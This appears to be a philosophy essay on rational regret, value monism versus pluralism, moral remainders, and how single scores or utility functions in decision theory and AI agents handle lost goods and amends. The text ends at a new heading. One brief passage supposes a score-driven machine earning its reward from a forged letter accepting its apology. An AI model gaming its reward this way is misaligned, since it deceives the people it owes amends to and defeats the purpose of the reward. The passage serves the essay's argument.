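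Brook doubts that the proportionality view can be a general account of regret. A fireman who can't reach a child because of the smoke will rationally regret failing to save the child, although he never chose between two goods. But the view concerns how we should feel about goods that don't exist, whatever prevented them, so it seems to cover the fireman too.

It is harder to say how much regret is fitting when there are many alternatives. In an example from Gartner's *Hurkov koncept racionalnega obžalovanja v perspektivi Dancyjevega moralnega partikularizma* (2020), you have to choose one of five equally attractive holidays. If each is worth 10 units and you regret each of the other four in proportion, you will have 40 units of regret against 10 units of pleasure. Hurka saw this problem and said that regret must have a limit. He also thought regret should weaken as the possibility of the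 lost good becomes more remote. One sensible limit is 10 units, the most you can have lost, because you could have taken only one of the other four holidays.

Gartner concludes that the holidays you didn't take no longer matter once you have chosen, and so give you no reason for regret. This follows only if a good can matter to us only by adding to the value of what we have chosen. The proportionality view denies that, since we can care about A's pleasure even though it adds nothing to B's.

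The proportionality view is more plausible for holidays than for tragedies. Sophie's two children matter equally, so the view implies that she should be as glad that one survived as she is pained that the other died. That is hard to believe, and nobody would think less of her if her grief overwhelmed her gladness. But Hurka's objection to step 2 requires only that some regret for a lost instance of a good be fitting, whatever the amount, and Sophie's regret clearly is. Her choice also wasn't between different kinds of value, unless each child's life is a separate kind.

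### Are two people's pleasures two values?

The Brown Electronic Article Review Service, an online forum where philosophers discussed new articles, published comments by Stocker and four others on Hurka's article, followed by Hurka's reply. Stocker accepted that you could rationally regret A's lost pleasure, but thought this was because A's pleasure and B's were different values.

One of Stocker's two reasons is the idea, which he associates with Kant's followers, that each person is a separate locus of value. It usually matters morally *who* is pleased, whereas he couldn't see how he could rationally regret watching the film *Fargo* at a cinema on 68th Street rather than having exactly the same pleasure at one on 83rd Street. A father who rightly spends most of his free time with his sick child can regret having so little time for the child's brother, and Stocker doubted that a monist could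 explain this.

Stocker's other reason concerns what he called the function from claims about goodness to claims about what we should do. Maximising is one such function. A theory on which we should give more to our own child than to a stranger assigns different moral weight to equal amounts of the same good, so Stocker counted it as pluralist. Otherwise, he warned, a theorist could make any theory look monist by putting all the differences into the function. She could say that there is only one good, but that it counts for more when it goes to someone we have made a promise to.

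Hurka replied that someone who cares how pleasure is distributed may value equality as a second good, and needn't treat each person's pleasure as a separate value. He added that an argument about distribution doesn't apply to his own cases, where pleasures differ in timing or felt quality and the agent is still just maximising. Finally, he argued that if Stocker meant that a theory is pluralist *because* it allows rational regret, Stocker was assuming what he had to prove, since "only pluralists can explain regret" would then mean only that no theory allows regret unless it allows regret.

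The charge of begging the question seems justified, but Stocker could fairly ask what makes a theory monist. He pointed out that any collection of things falls under some general heading, such as "thing" or "good", so a hedonist's theory isn't monist just because she can call everything on her list "pleasure". Hurka answered that a theory is monist if it gives the same explanation of why each good thing is good.

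Counting the explanations of why things are good is a better test for monism than counting the sorts of things that are good. Heathwood notes that a pleasure one has on a Tuesday isn't good *because* it happens on a Tuesday, and that its coming from drinking coffee may be just as irrelevant. A hedonist will say that A's pleasure is good because it is a pleasure, and she will say the same of B's, so she can regret losing A and still be a monist. Someone who thinks that understanding is good simply because it is understanding, and pleasure simply because it is pleasure, gives two explanations and is a pluralist.

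Stocker's view also has an awkward consequence, which Johnson points out even though he thinks the argument against monism is good. Someone who has written the best philosophy paper she could may still regret not having written a different one. If rational regret always requires different kinds of good, the two papers must be different kinds of good, and so must any two things a person could have to choose between. Hooker ends his comment wondering how anyone could have believed that different people's pleasures are different kinds of good.

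Hurka thought we should reject such a view because a simpler theory with perhaps five, twelve or twenty kinds of good would allow all the same regrets. Brook objected that the more complicated of two theories may still be true. Hurka conceded this in principle, but answered that if the theories have the same practical implications, choosing between them has little moral interest.

### Many goods, one kind of goodness

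Stocker and Hurka may partly have been arguing about different things. Tucker, in *Two Kinds of Value Pluralism*, distinguishes *weak pluralism*, the view that several properties make things good, from *strong pluralism*, the view that there are several irreducible kinds of goodness. A weak pluralist can think that pleasure and understanding are good for different reasons but have the same kind of goodness. A strong pluralist thinks they have different kinds of goodness, which Tucker takes to mean that nobody can measure them on a common scale, even in principle.

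Tucker counts Stocker as a strong pluralist, but Blum (2023), in *Value Pluralism versus Value Monism*, counts him as a moderate one because Stocker allows comparisons between fundamental values. Stocker's comment on Hurka supports Blum's reading, since he says there that a theory isn't monist merely because it can compare all the goods it recognises.

Justin Klocksiem tries to keep what is attractive in both positions. His theory has just one morally crucial sort of value, which is why Blum lists him as a monist, but several distinct properties can have this value. In Tucker's terms, he is a weak pluralist. He can say that the beach offers more value than the discussion but still lacks understanding, which is worth having in itself. He can also compare the two, because their value is of the same sort.

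A strong pluralist will object that on this theory the woman on the beach gave up a smaller amount of goodness for a larger one, so her regret is as silly as regret for the medium milkshake. But this objection mistakes what people want. Heathwood suggests that the valuable thing itself, in this case the understanding, is worth having, not the property of being valuable. A woman who has to sell her piano to buy a more expensive violin can miss the piano, although money can measure the value of both.

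Heathwood also points out that a hedonist can defend herself in the same way. If the choice is between the *pleasure* of the beach and the *pleasure* of the discussion, she can say that both are good and very different. So if Klocksiem can explain regret by pointing to what someone has lost, monists who think that only one kind of thing is good can probably do so too.

### In what respect was the lesser option better?

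McIntyre thinks this leaves something out. Suppose you correctly predict that an Edith Wharton novel will give you more pleasure than a collection of her short stories. You read the novel but regret missing the particular pleasure of finishing a story in one sitting. A hedonist can say that the stories would have given you a pleasure with a different character. But McIntyre asks why you would miss that character if it has no value of its own. If it does have value, pleasure isn't the only good. A pluralist can avoid this problem by saying that the stories were better in one respect and worse in another.

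One of Hurka's two answers was that regret needn't involve the thought that the lesser option was better in any respect. Before choosing between a novel and some stories, you can want the outcome in which you read the stories instead of the novel, because it would be good. After choosing the novel, you can regret that this outcome didn't happen. You regret missing the pleasure itself, and its character matters only because it makes this pleasure different from the one you had.

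Hurka's other answer was that a monist *can* find a respect in which the lesser option was better. If you gave 10 units to B, giving 5 to A would have been worse overall but better for A, or in A's life. McIntyre objected that such regret rests on a kind of error, because it evaluates an option by only some of the relevant facts. Hurka was unsure whether she was right, but he pointed out that a pluralist who regrets missing some knowledge also considers only one of the relevant values, so if this is an error, pluralists make it too.

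This reply works, although there may be no error for either side to worry about. Thinking only about A for a moment is a mistake only if the person then concludes that she should have chosen A. The official can spend a whole evening thinking only about the graves and still remember why she opened the gate.

In *Against 'Good For'/'Well-Being', for 'Simply Good'* (2021), Hurka denies that "good for" expresses a separate evaluative concept of central importance to ethics. If that is right, he can't rely on "better for A" as a further sort of value. But he can still say that the lesser option would have put more good in A's life, which is all his reply requires.

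Johnson similarly objects that if rationality requires only producing the best outcome, a monist has no evident reason to care that the lost pleasure was A's. If the monist cares because A deserved it or is a friend, then justice or friendship is a second good. But Hurka wasn't offering a theory of rational action. Wanting something is different from choosing it, and we constantly want things it would be irrational to choose. The holiday puzzle arises only if regret is a sort of belated choice, so that anyone who regrets missing the lesser holiday must think she should have taken it.

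McIntyre has another example that seems to count against step 1. After eating two bagels, you may feel too full and slightly regret not having stopped at one, even though one wouldn't have been enough. You had the pleasure of the first bagel in either case, so the greater good seems to include the lesser one, but your regret is still reasonable. A hedonist can easily explain this regret, since being too full is unpleasant and you would have avoided it by stopping at one. The example shows that we should compare whole outcomes and not just their pleasures, but explaining the regret doesn't require a second value.

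The milkshakes are a harder case for Hurka. Suppose a large chocolate milkshake is worth 10 units and a medium one 9. Regretting the medium one would be absurd, because the large one gives you all the same pleasure. Now suppose the medium one is made with very slightly darker chocolate. Its pleasure feels different, so the large one no longer includes it, and the proportionality view seems to make 9 units' worth of regret fitting. A tiny change in flavour shouldn't make that much difference. Heathwood observes that regret seems less rational as two pleasures become more alike, whereas under Hurka's rule it depends on how good the lost pleasure was.

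A defender could say that regret increases with both the value of the lost pleasure and its difference from the one chosen. But this raises McIntyre's question again, because it is unclear why a hedonist should care about differences that don't affect how pleasant anything is. The choice between times has the same weakness. If you hear a concert on Tuesday and miss an almost identical one on Wednesday, it is hard to see what you have to regret.

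Hurka's case of two people doesn't have this problem. Even if A and B would enjoy the same meal in exactly the same way, it is no less regrettable that one of them goes hungry. That case alone refutes step 2, which says that a choice between two goods of the same kind never leaves anything out. It is also the most important case for moral remainders, because the official and Sophie are pained by what happened to other people, not by pleasures they missed themselves.

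### Regretting the situation or the choice

Blum thinks that even a case involving two people doesn't help a strict monist. His main example is a mayor who rightly decides to build a highway through a forest to relieve congestion, and regrets the loss of the forest. If a monist measures the highway and the forest as quantities of one value, Blum sees nothing for the mayor to regret. Defenders of monism reply with a case like Hurka's, in which someone can give 8 units of pleasure to A or 10 to B. Blum answers that the agent can regret being in a situation where she can't help both people, but that this isn't the same as regretting that she chose B. He cites Mason's remark that such an agent may simply feel sorry for A, without any moral loss, because the value is pleasure and not *A's* pleasure.

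Other philosophers use the same distinction to defend monism. According to Heathwood, Peter Schaber and Klocksiem reply that in these cases we rationally regret that we couldn't have both goods, which a monist can regret too. Roy Sorensen, whom Gartner discusses, similarly thinks that when two options are equally good, a person can regret having to choose but not choosing one over the other.

Heathwood objects that if we tend to confuse regret at not having both goods with regret at not having chosen the lesser one, we should also confuse them when choosing between milkshakes, since we can't have both of those either. Yet nobody thinks it rational to regret passing up the medium milkshake. So there must be more to regret in the beach case, and the person who chose the beach misses the discussion in particular.

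Blum's distinction is real, but he asks monists to justify a kind of regret that pluralists can't justify either. His mayor thinks that building the highway was best, all things considered, and doesn't wish she had decided differently. She regrets that the forest is gone and that her decision destroyed it. Someone who chose B can likewise regret that A went without and that her decision caused this. As Williams said of agent-regret, this need not involve wishing, all things considered, that one had acted otherwise. Neither a pluralist nor a monist has reason to regret the right choice in the sense of wishing they had made another, but both can regret the loss it caused.

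Mason's remark about feeling sorry for A is also less damaging than it looks. A hedonist values pleasure as something people feel, not as a substance that exists apart from them. When A misses out on 5 units of pleasure, the world contains 5 fewer units than it would have if both people had been pleased, and the hedonist can identify A as the person who lacks them.

Blum thinks a *moderate* monist can explain regret. On this view there is one fundamental value, but it varies in quality as well as quantity, as John Stuart Mill thought pleasure did. Someone who chooses one kind of pleasure can regret missing another kind that matters in its own way. To show that these kinds aren't separate values, Blum compares pleasure to a genus and its kinds to species. A square is a rectangle with equal sides, and being a rectangle is part of what makes it a square. Similarly, the pleasure of eating ice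 cream is a pleasure with a certain felt quality, and being a pleasure is part of what makes it what it is. Pleasure in general is therefore more fundamental than its kinds.

The comparison shows that pleasure can be more fundamental than its species, but it doesn't explain what makes one species better than another. Blum says a pleasure's special felt quality explains why it matters in its own way. If that quality adds value, it seems to be a second thing that makes experiences good, and by Tucker's test the theory is pluralist. Blum suggests that a full understanding of the nature of pleasure would explain why some kinds count for more, but he doesn't provide one. He concludes that moderate monism and moderate pluralism are both defensible, although he thinks pluralists may be better able to explain why knowledge of the universe and a selfless act are both valuable.

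### Regret as a useful disposition

Utilitarians have another explanation of regret, which doesn't require anything good to be missing. R. M. Hare, whose view of guilt Walzer had criticised, developed this explanation in *Moral Thinking* (1981), which distinguishes two levels of moral thought. At the *critical* level, an impartial, fully informed person would work out which act best satisfied everyone's preferences. People rarely have the time or knowledge for this, and they easily deceive themselves in their own favour. So they do most of their moral thinking at the *intuitive* level, using fairly simple principles such as "keep your promises". They learn these so thoroughly that breaking one is painful. Critical thinking selects the principles and settles conflicts between them.

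On Hare's theory, the official concludes through critical thinking that she should open the gate, but her attachment to keeping promises remains after she has found a real exception. It is better that it remains, because the discomfort keeps her from finding too many exceptions when she is tired or under pressure. A utilitarian can therefore approve of her regret even though she did what she should have done and only one value was at stake.

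If regret should depend only on how good the lost thing was, as the proportionality view holds, then a stranger who reads about the burial ground has as much to regret as the official who flooded it. McIntyre made a related point when she said that, strictly speaking, people can regret only what is connected with their own choices. Hurka wasn't persuaded, and thought regret could in any case follow the same rule of proportion as other attitudes to good things. But that rule alone doesn't explain agent-regret, the regret people feel about their own actions. Hare can explain it, because a disposition to keep one's promises works by making one feel bad about breaking one's *own*.

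But a feeling can be useful without being fitting, as Cholbi said about guilt. Suppose a captain trains his crew to dread whistling on board because dread keeps them alert. The dread may save lives, but whistling isn't dreadful. Hare's explanation would apply equally well to the crew's dread and to the official's regret about flooding the graves, yet only she seems to be right about something.

Or suppose the official retires the next morning and will never make another public promise. A pill would remove her regret without changing how she acts. Hare can say that it was good for her to be disposed to feel such regret, but this gives her little reason to keep feeling it now. The community would have reason to object if she took the pill, because she would no longer feel anything about what she had done to them.

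A utilitarian might answer that "fitting" only means "belonging to a disposition that people have good reason to cultivate". That is consistent, but she would then have to call the crew's dread fitting too. It would be better to admit that Hare was explaining why people should be disposed to feel regret, not what makes regret appropriate.

Ole Moen offers a simpler explanation, which Blum discusses. People may regret giving up a smaller value for a larger one because they are emotionally attached to what they gave up. Blum replies that an observer with no attachment to the forest will still think the mayor has reason to regret losing it. This reply works well against Moen but less well against Hare, since observers have usually learned the same principles as the person they are judging.

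A monist can accept both Hare's and Hurka's accounts. She can say that the community's loss makes the official's regret fitting, and that Hare explains why people should have feelings strong enough to keep them from causing such losses lightly. Neither account supplies a reason to feel compunction about the broken promise itself, apart from the community's loss.

Adding more values may not supply a reason for compunction. A pluralist can count graves, lives, knowledge and beauty as goods and still think that the official should produce the best combination of them. Heathwood distinguishes pluralism about what is good from pluralism about obligation, of which Ross's list of duties is an example. Someone could believe that pleasure is the only good and also that people have a duty to keep promises that doesn't depend on how much pleasure this produces. She would be a monist about value, but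 she could say that the official has reason to feel compunction for breaking her word to the community.

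## What a single score keeps and what it discards

A couple comparing two flats might give each one points for rent, light and distance from work, then take the flat with the higher total. They can still keep the sheet that shows how they reached each total. An agent that ranks every option on one scale can likewise keep a record of what went into each score, and it risks losing sight of those who lost out from its choice only if it discards that record.

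### Two decisions with the same total

Suppose the official scores each decision by how much better or worse it is than leaving the gate shut. Opening the gate saves the town (+10) and destroys the burial ground (−7), so the net score is 3. On another occasion, opening it saves a farmer's stock (+4) and floods a fallow field (−1), so the net score is again 3. She should open the gate both times, and the score is enough to show that. But an inspector who reads only "3" in the log can't tell which decision left people with a complaint against her.

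The inspector would do better with a log that listed gains and losses separately. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (Flanigan and Si, 2026) uses a similar model to study how people want automated decision rules to work. For each option, the model separately adds up the support from a person's priorities, such as saving the most people and protecting her family. The sum of the two totals is the *valence* of the choice, and the difference between them is its *decisiveness*. If a runaway trolley will hit either your mother or a thousand strangers, both options have strong support, so valence is high and decisiveness may be low. If it will hit either an old sandwich or a plastic bag, valence and decisiveness are both low. Many standard models of choice keep only the difference, so they can't distinguish these cases.

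Valence is 10 + 7 = 17 for the burial ground and 4 + 1 = 5 for the field, and decisiveness is 3 for both. Flanigan and Si count a choice as conflicted when its decisiveness is small relative to its valence. The ratios here are about 18% and 60%, so with a cut-off of a third, only the burial ground would count as a conflict. In their model, a conflicted person can't answer decisively. The official could, so her low ratio reflects how much she gave up rather than uncertainty.

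Even the separate figures don't show whether the official made a promise, because she might have scored the loss at −7 even if she had promised nobody anything. The log therefore also needs a non-numerical record of what she promised and to whom. Keeping this record need not change which option wins, and a monist can keep it as easily as a pluralist can.

Some designers keep the totals apart for a different reason. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) describes a program that learns by trial and error and keeps two running estimates, one of the reward it can expect and one of how many rules it will break. If designers instead subtracted a penalty for each violation, and rewards had no upper limit, the program might find a reward large enough to make breaking a rule worthwhile. Multiplying the reward by zero after a violation doesn't work either, because it would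 raise a negative reward to zero and treat two violations as no worse than one.

This argument is about how to choose, and it doesn't fit the official's case, because she was right to let a large enough good outweigh her promise. A count of violations also leaves out who suffered from them.

### A score that prescribes repair

Someone might object that after the flood, an agent guided by a score has no reason to do anything about the promise, because the graves are gone and nothing she does now will change the −7.

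The objection is right about some scores but not all. A *utility function* assigns a number to each thing an agent might bring about, which can be a whole history and not just a final result. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) defines a history as the sequence of an agent's actions and observations, and gives each history a utility between 0 and 1. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) likewise treats goals as preferences between histories, or between probability distributions over histories when the outcome is uncertain. The value of an act can then depend on what came before it.

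Suppose that apologising to people and restoring what one can costs 2, and that doing so is worth 3 after a broken promise and nothing otherwise. The scores are then:

| History | Score |
|---|---|
| Gate stays shut | 0 |
| Water destroys the burial ground, no repair | 10 − 7 = 3 |
| Water destroys the burial ground, then repair | 10 − 7 − 2 + 3 = 4 |
| Water covers the fallow field, no repair | 4 − 1 = 3 |
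| Water covers the fallow field, then repair | 4 − 1 − 2 = 1 |

An official who maximises this score will make amends to the community but not to anyone for the field. So a single score can prescribe the duty to make amends that Ross and Gardner described.

To maximise a score of this kind, the agent has to remember more than the score so far. On the morning after the flood, the net score is 3 in both cases, so an agent that had kept only that figure would not know whether an apology was worth 3 or nothing.

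The numbers must also rank breaking the promise and making amends above breaking it without amends, but below keeping it. Leaving the town aside, breaking the promise and making amends comes to −7 − 2 + 3 = −6, which is better than −7 but worse than keeping the promise. If amends were worth 10, the total would be +1, and the official would score higher by breaking the promise and apologising than by keeping it. *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) ranks a repaired violation between an unrepaired one and no violation, as does Governatori and Rotolo's logic.

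Programs that learn from rewards usually add them up step by step. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) proves that an agent's preferences can satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice and still be impossible to represent as a sum of rewards. If they also satisfy an additivity axiom, a sum is enough. Otherwise the agent may need a second signal that multiplies later rewards. The official's scores can be summed, provided that her record of the situation includes the promise. If an insincere apology halved the worth of everything she later did for the community, she would need either a multiplier or a further entry in the record.

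*Formal Ethical Obligations in Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) gives a simple example of a reward-maximising agent acquiring a duty after a breach. A drone receives a high reward at a checkpoint, so it is obliged to reach it with a probability of at least 0.7. If it slips north towards a playground, it acquires a new obligation to return to the start, where it can try again. The researchers forced the drone north, then checked whether the new obligation held. The drone's new duty comes from a reward it can still collect, but the official has no second chance to keep the graves dry, so her score has to give weight to the amends themselves.

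A score can also give an agent a reason to avoid conflicts. In *Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022), one rule may override another, but the agent still violates the overridden rule when it obeys the stronger one. The paper suggests that designers might want to impose a smaller punishment for this, so that the agent learns to avoid situations where the two rules clash. The official's −7 works in the same way. If she knew that the flood was coming, it would justify giving up as many as 7 points for a second channel that saved both the town and the graves, though it doesn't change what she should do on the night of the flood.

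### What pluralists can say in reply

A pluralist will ask where the 7 came from, since the community would never have supplied a figure. Subtracting 7 from 10 makes sense only if lives and graves are comparable, which the pluralist disputes.

A defender of the score can answer that the official did rank the town above the graves, and that any two numbers can represent this ranking as long as the town's is larger. The ranking is enough to decide whether to open the gate but not whether to make repairs, because amends that cost 2 are worth making if their value is 3 but not if it is 1. Whatever her theory of value, the official has to decide how much to spend on restoration, but she can do so by talking to the community instead of consulting a scale.

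It is also too easy to find a score that prescribes repair. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* points out that we can get an agent to follow a fixed policy by giving it +1 whenever it follows the policy and −1 whenever it doesn't. We could do this for an official who always apologises, or for one who apologises only on Tuesdays. The repair example therefore shows that a score can prescribe amends, but it doesn't explain why she owes them. Stocker's warning about putting all the differences into the function applies here too.

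Pluralists also reply that an agent that makes amends to raise its score does so for the wrong reason. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) similarly criticises teaching machines ethics through rewards, which tends to mean judging acts purely by their consequences. It proposes an agent that recognises certain facts as moral reasons, infers obligations from them and is bound by those obligations. Such an agent would apologise because it had broken a promise.

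One answer is that a utility function may only describe what someone chooses. A woman who apologises because she broke her word has never seen the function that fits her behaviour, and it plays no part in her reasons. This answer works for people but is less convincing for a machine that calculates the score and acts on the result. Suppose such a machine gets its 3 points when it observes that the community has accepted its apology. A forged letter of acceptance would earn the same 3 points, whereas someone who apologised because she owed the community an apology would be horrified to learn of the forgery.

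A designer could avoid this by rewarding the apology instead of the letter. The machine would then do the right thing, and for some kinds of amends that is most of what matters. For example, a community can visit a rebuilt place of remembrance whatever the builder's motives were. But an apology is supposed to express regret, and people who learn that someone apologised only to raise a score may reasonably feel that they never received one.

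### Regret in decision theory

Decision theorists and people who design learning algorithms use the word "regret" for something that has little to do with Williams's lorry driver. In their sense, regret is the difference between the value of the best available option and the value of the option the agent took. Flanigan and Si define it in this way. If U(F) is the total value of a decision rule F, added up over all of a person's priorities, and F* is a rule with the highest total, then the regret of another rule F̂ is

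Regret(F̂) = U(F*) − U(F̂).

They use it to measure how much a learning program loses by misjudging what someone wants. They don't claim that the person would prefer the rule with the highest total.

In *Bounded Morality*, Kanwal, Tran and Mineault (2026) apply the same idea to ethics and call it "moral regret". This is the amount of moral value that an agent with limited time and computing power loses compared with an ideal agent that takes everyone into account and follows every consequence.

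In their example, a moderator tries to reduce polarisation in a network of two extremists, two moderates and one person who connects them. The moderator can sanction only the extremists, or the connector as well. Sanctions cause resentment, which fades slowly. If the moderator looks two steps ahead, sanctioning all three people seems better, scoring −0.088 against −0.297. Over an unlimited period, the backlash makes it worse, at −0.955 against −0.634. The short-sighted moderator therefore has a regret of about 0.32. A moderator who sanctions only the extremists has no regret, although the score is still −0.634 and the people are still polarised and resentful.

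Regret in this sense is always zero after the best choice. If the official can only open the gate or leave it shut, her regret is 0 if she opens it and 3 if she doesn't. These figures are the same for the burial ground and the fallow field. If she can also make amends, opening the gate without doing so gives her a regret of 1, because the best available history scores 4. Making amends reduces her regret to zero, even though the graves are still gone.

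This measure does not capture the regret that puzzles philosophers. Someone who regrets a choice she rightly believes was best has zero regret in the technical sense. Both uses of the word are reasonable, since people also regret missing a better outcome, as when someone sells her house a year too early. But a designer who builds a system to minimise "moral regret" might take a score of zero to mean that nobody has anything to complain about.

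Kanwal and colleagues define moral progress as reducing expected regret with the same resources. By that measure, an official who always picks the better of two terrible options has no room for progress. They also allow for longer-term progress, when changes in culture, institutions or technology alter what moral problems require of people's reasoning. A second flood channel might count as such a change, but it would mainly help her by adding a better option rather than by helping her choose among the ones she has.

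Their model of rule-based ethics is closer to what the official faces. It gives a score of minus infinity to any course of action that breaks a rule. As the agent considers more people and a longer period, there may be no permitted course left. If the official's rules are "keep your promises" and "never let a town drown", both of her options score minus infinity. These scores show that both options involve wrongdoing, but they don't help her choose between them. Her ordinary scores, 3 for opening the gate and 0 for leaving it shut, show which option to choose but not that anything is wrong with it.

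### Nussbaum's two questions

Nussbaum (2000), in *The Costs of Tragedy*, distinguished two questions about choices. The *obvious question* is "what shall we do?", and it arises in every choice. The *tragic question* is whether any of the available options is free from serious moral wrongdoing, and it arises only in some choices.

Nussbaum criticized *cost-benefit analysis*, in which governments estimate the costs and benefits of each policy, usually in money, and compare the totals. She granted that this helps to answer the obvious question, but argued that it doesn't help anyone to ask or answer the tragic one. She also argued that it often hides a tragic situation by making it seem that only the obvious question matters.

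Nussbaum (2011), in *Creating Capabilities*, argues that cost-benefit analysis misses how some losses differ from others in kind and not only in size. She lists ten central capabilities, things that people must be able to do or be to live with dignity, including bodily health, play and having a say in politics. A just society would bring every citizen up to a minimum level of each, and a large amount of one can't make up for too little of another. Someone whose government violates her religious freedom has a claim against it even if she is comfortable, well fed and secure in every other way. When two capabilities conflict, somebody has to bear a loss of this different kind, one that nobody in a fully just society would bear.

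Nussbaum's main example is a family in India so poor that the parents keep their children out of school because they need the wages. An economist would ask how to trade schooling against income. Nussbaum thinks we should first notice that either choice wrongs the children, and then ask how to create a future in which parents don't face that choice. The state of Kerala introduced flexible school hours and a free midday meal that was worth more than the wages the children lost. According to Nussbaum, this virtually wiped out illiteracy in the state, and India's Supreme Court later made the meal compulsory in all government schools.

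The example shows that a government can sometimes remove a tragic choice, but an economist could have proposed the same meals. Cost-benefit analysis can compare any options on the list, and school meals would probably have done well. But the tragic question gives people a reason to keep looking for other options even after they have used the analysis to find the best one on the list.

Nussbaum doesn't think tragic choices are always hard to make. The economist Amartya Sen held that in tragic cases we can't rank one option above another, so economists are wrong to demand a complete ranking. Nussbaum agrees that they are wrong to demand one, but she thinks the options in a tragic case can sometimes be ranked. In Aeschylus's *Seven against Thebes*, Eteocles chooses to kill his brother, which is a horrible wrong, but the alternative, the destruction of the whole city, is clearly worse. For the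 official, too, the obvious question has a clear answer, and on Nussbaum's view the answer to the tragic question is no.

Philosophers who think the official did no wrong will answer the tragic question differently. They can still ask whether every option leaves somebody with an unmet claim, which is a weaker version of the question. That is the information the community needs, and the net score leaves it out for the same reason.

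### What defenders of cost-benefit analysis can reply

In *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, the judge and legal scholar Posner (2000) commented on the conference papers published in the same journal issue as Nussbaum's. He defended the method on pragmatic grounds, arguing that its value for making policy doesn't depend on solving philosophical problems. If he is right, a government can use it without deciding whether lives and graves are comparable. This is mostly compatible with Nussbaum's view, since she also thought the method useful for answering the obvious question. She worried that people who use it will stop asking the tragic question.

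A single score hides a wrong even when the calculation includes it. An analyst could subtract 2 because flooding the graves would break a promise, reducing the net score from 3 to 1. But a reader who sees only the 1 can't tell whether the choice involves flooding graves or breaking a promise.

A better reply is that the method lets an analyst publish more than the total. She can list each cost, name the people who bear it and mark any cost that violates someone's entitlement. This would meet most of Nussbaum's complaint, because officials would have the answers to both questions, but anyone who gives this reply concedes that the total alone wasn't enough.

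The New Republic's *Your Money or Your Life* reviews a book by Frank Ackerman and Lisa Heinzerling, who think that cost-benefit analysis blinds people to the values at stake and that deaths are not mere "costs". They want governments to take precautions even where the science is uncertain. Defenders of a single score can reply that a government that refuses to put a figure on a life still has a limited budget. Suppose it spends a sum on a safety rule that saves one person, when the same money would have saved fifty people elsewhere. Those fifty also had a claim to protection, and without a common measure nobody may notice what happened to them. The tragic question doesn't help the government choose, because some people will die whichever option it picks, so the answer is the same either way.

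The tragic question can also lose its point if people ask it too freely. Nussbaum admits that if we set the minimum levels too high, tragic conflicts will be everywhere and ingenuity won't resolve them. A developer could describe any planning decision that went against him as a violation of his entitlements. People who ask the tragic question therefore need judgement to decide which losses count, just as cost-benefit analysts do.

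A different criticism is that Nussbaum is too hopeful. According to van Domselaar's *The fragility of rightness* (2014), Nussbaum treats tragedy mainly as a sign that society has gone wrong somewhere and should plan better, and she accused Williams of offering "a recipe for social lassitude". Van Domselaar accepts that careful reasoning and good institutions will prevent many conflicts, but argues that some will remain because of time pressure, the limits of technology and the physical world. This seems right, since a flood may come that is too large for the channels the official builds. People who have already lost something also need more than a promise that it won't happen to anyone else. Nussbaum partly allows for this, since she says that we should move people closer to the minimum at once, even when we can't yet bring them up to it.

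### Choosing before the values are reconciled

The official could say that saving the town was better overall, but Sartre's pupil couldn't say that about either of his options. London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, describe a formal theory of such choices that the philosopher Isaac Levi published in 1990. Levi thought an agent's values might remain unreconciled either because she lacked time to reconcile them or because no single correct trade-off existed. London and Mohseni add a third reason: on some moral theories, it would be wrong to trade one value against the other even if she could.

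Levi's agent considers every weighted average of her values, rather than picking one set of weights, and keeps any option that ranks best on at least one average. If several options remain, she chooses among them by some further value, such as caution. Her choices may then not fit any utility function.

Suppose the official measures benefits to the town and harm to the graves separately. Opening the gate scores +10 for the town and −7 for the graves, and leaving it shut scores 0 for both. If the graves have weight *g* and the town has weight 1 − *g*, opening the gate scores 10(1 − *g*) − 7*g*, or 10 − 17*g*. Opening it is therefore better when *g* is less than 10/17, or about 0.59, and leaving it shut is better when *g* is greater. If every weight is allowed, neither option can be ruled out, even though the town drowns if the gate stays shut. An official who is sure that she must save the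 town has already ruled out weights above 10/17, and most people would agree with her.

The theory fits Sartre's pupil better. If he stays with his mother, he hasn't concluded that the war mattered less, because he never settled how much either mattered. It is therefore easy to see why the claim he didn't act on would still trouble him. He also can't calculate his regret in the technical sense, since the best available option depends on which weights he uses.

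### Refining the options

London and Mohseni suggest that the agent can escape some of these conflicts, without weighing the values, by describing her options in more detail. "Open the gate" covers many acts. Perhaps she could open it a little several days before the flood peaks, so that the water passes below the graves, or open it fully on the night. If the gradual release scores +11 for the town and 0 for the graves, it is better for the town than any other option and no worse for the graves than leaving the gate shut, so she can choose it whatever weight she gives to each.

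Their theorem concerns an agent with two values and two options, A and not-A, where A is better on one value and worse on the other. She splits A into two more specific versions without knowing how good each will turn out to be. According to the theorem, she has some chance of finding a version at least as good as every other option on both values, and strictly better on at least one.

The important assumption is that the outcomes she regards as possible include at least a small region in which one version beats everything else in this way. The proof then takes only a line or two, because any such region has a probability above zero. The conclusion is therefore not much stronger than the assumption. The theorem also doesn't establish how large the chance is, and it could be one in a million. London and Mohseni call the assumption mild because it fails only if the agent is certain that no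 such option exists, but Sophie could reasonably be certain of that.

They also assume that the agent's present rating of an option equals the average rating she expects to give it after thinking more carefully. Suppose the two ways of opening the gate are equally likely, and opening it on the night scores +10 for the town and −7 for the graves. Before she distinguished the two ways, she should have rated "open the gate" at +10.5 for the town and −3.5 for the graves. If she had rated it at −7 for the graves, and that was the worst possible score, she would have had to expect −7 from every version, and would have had no reason to hope that thinking further could reveal a way to save them.

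London and Mohseni prove a more general result for agents with a single utility function. If an agent thinks two versions of her best option might differ in value, and she loses nothing by investigating, she should expect to gain from it, because she can then choose the better version instead of getting an average of the two. If investigating does involve some loss, and she expects each step to bring a smaller gain than the one before, she should continue as long as the next step's expected gain is at least as large as the loss from taking it.

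*Quasi-Dilemmas for Artificial Moral Agents* (2018) gives similar advice to people who build machines that make moral choices. A *quasi-dilemma* looks like a dilemma, but the agent doesn't know whether some less obvious plan would satisfy every moral requirement. The paper argues that machines should search for such a plan before they accept that they have to violate a requirement. The official had months to search before the flood. On the night itself, with the levee about to break, she might have lost the town by spending another hour looking for a better way to open the gate.

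## How people respond to choices between sacred values

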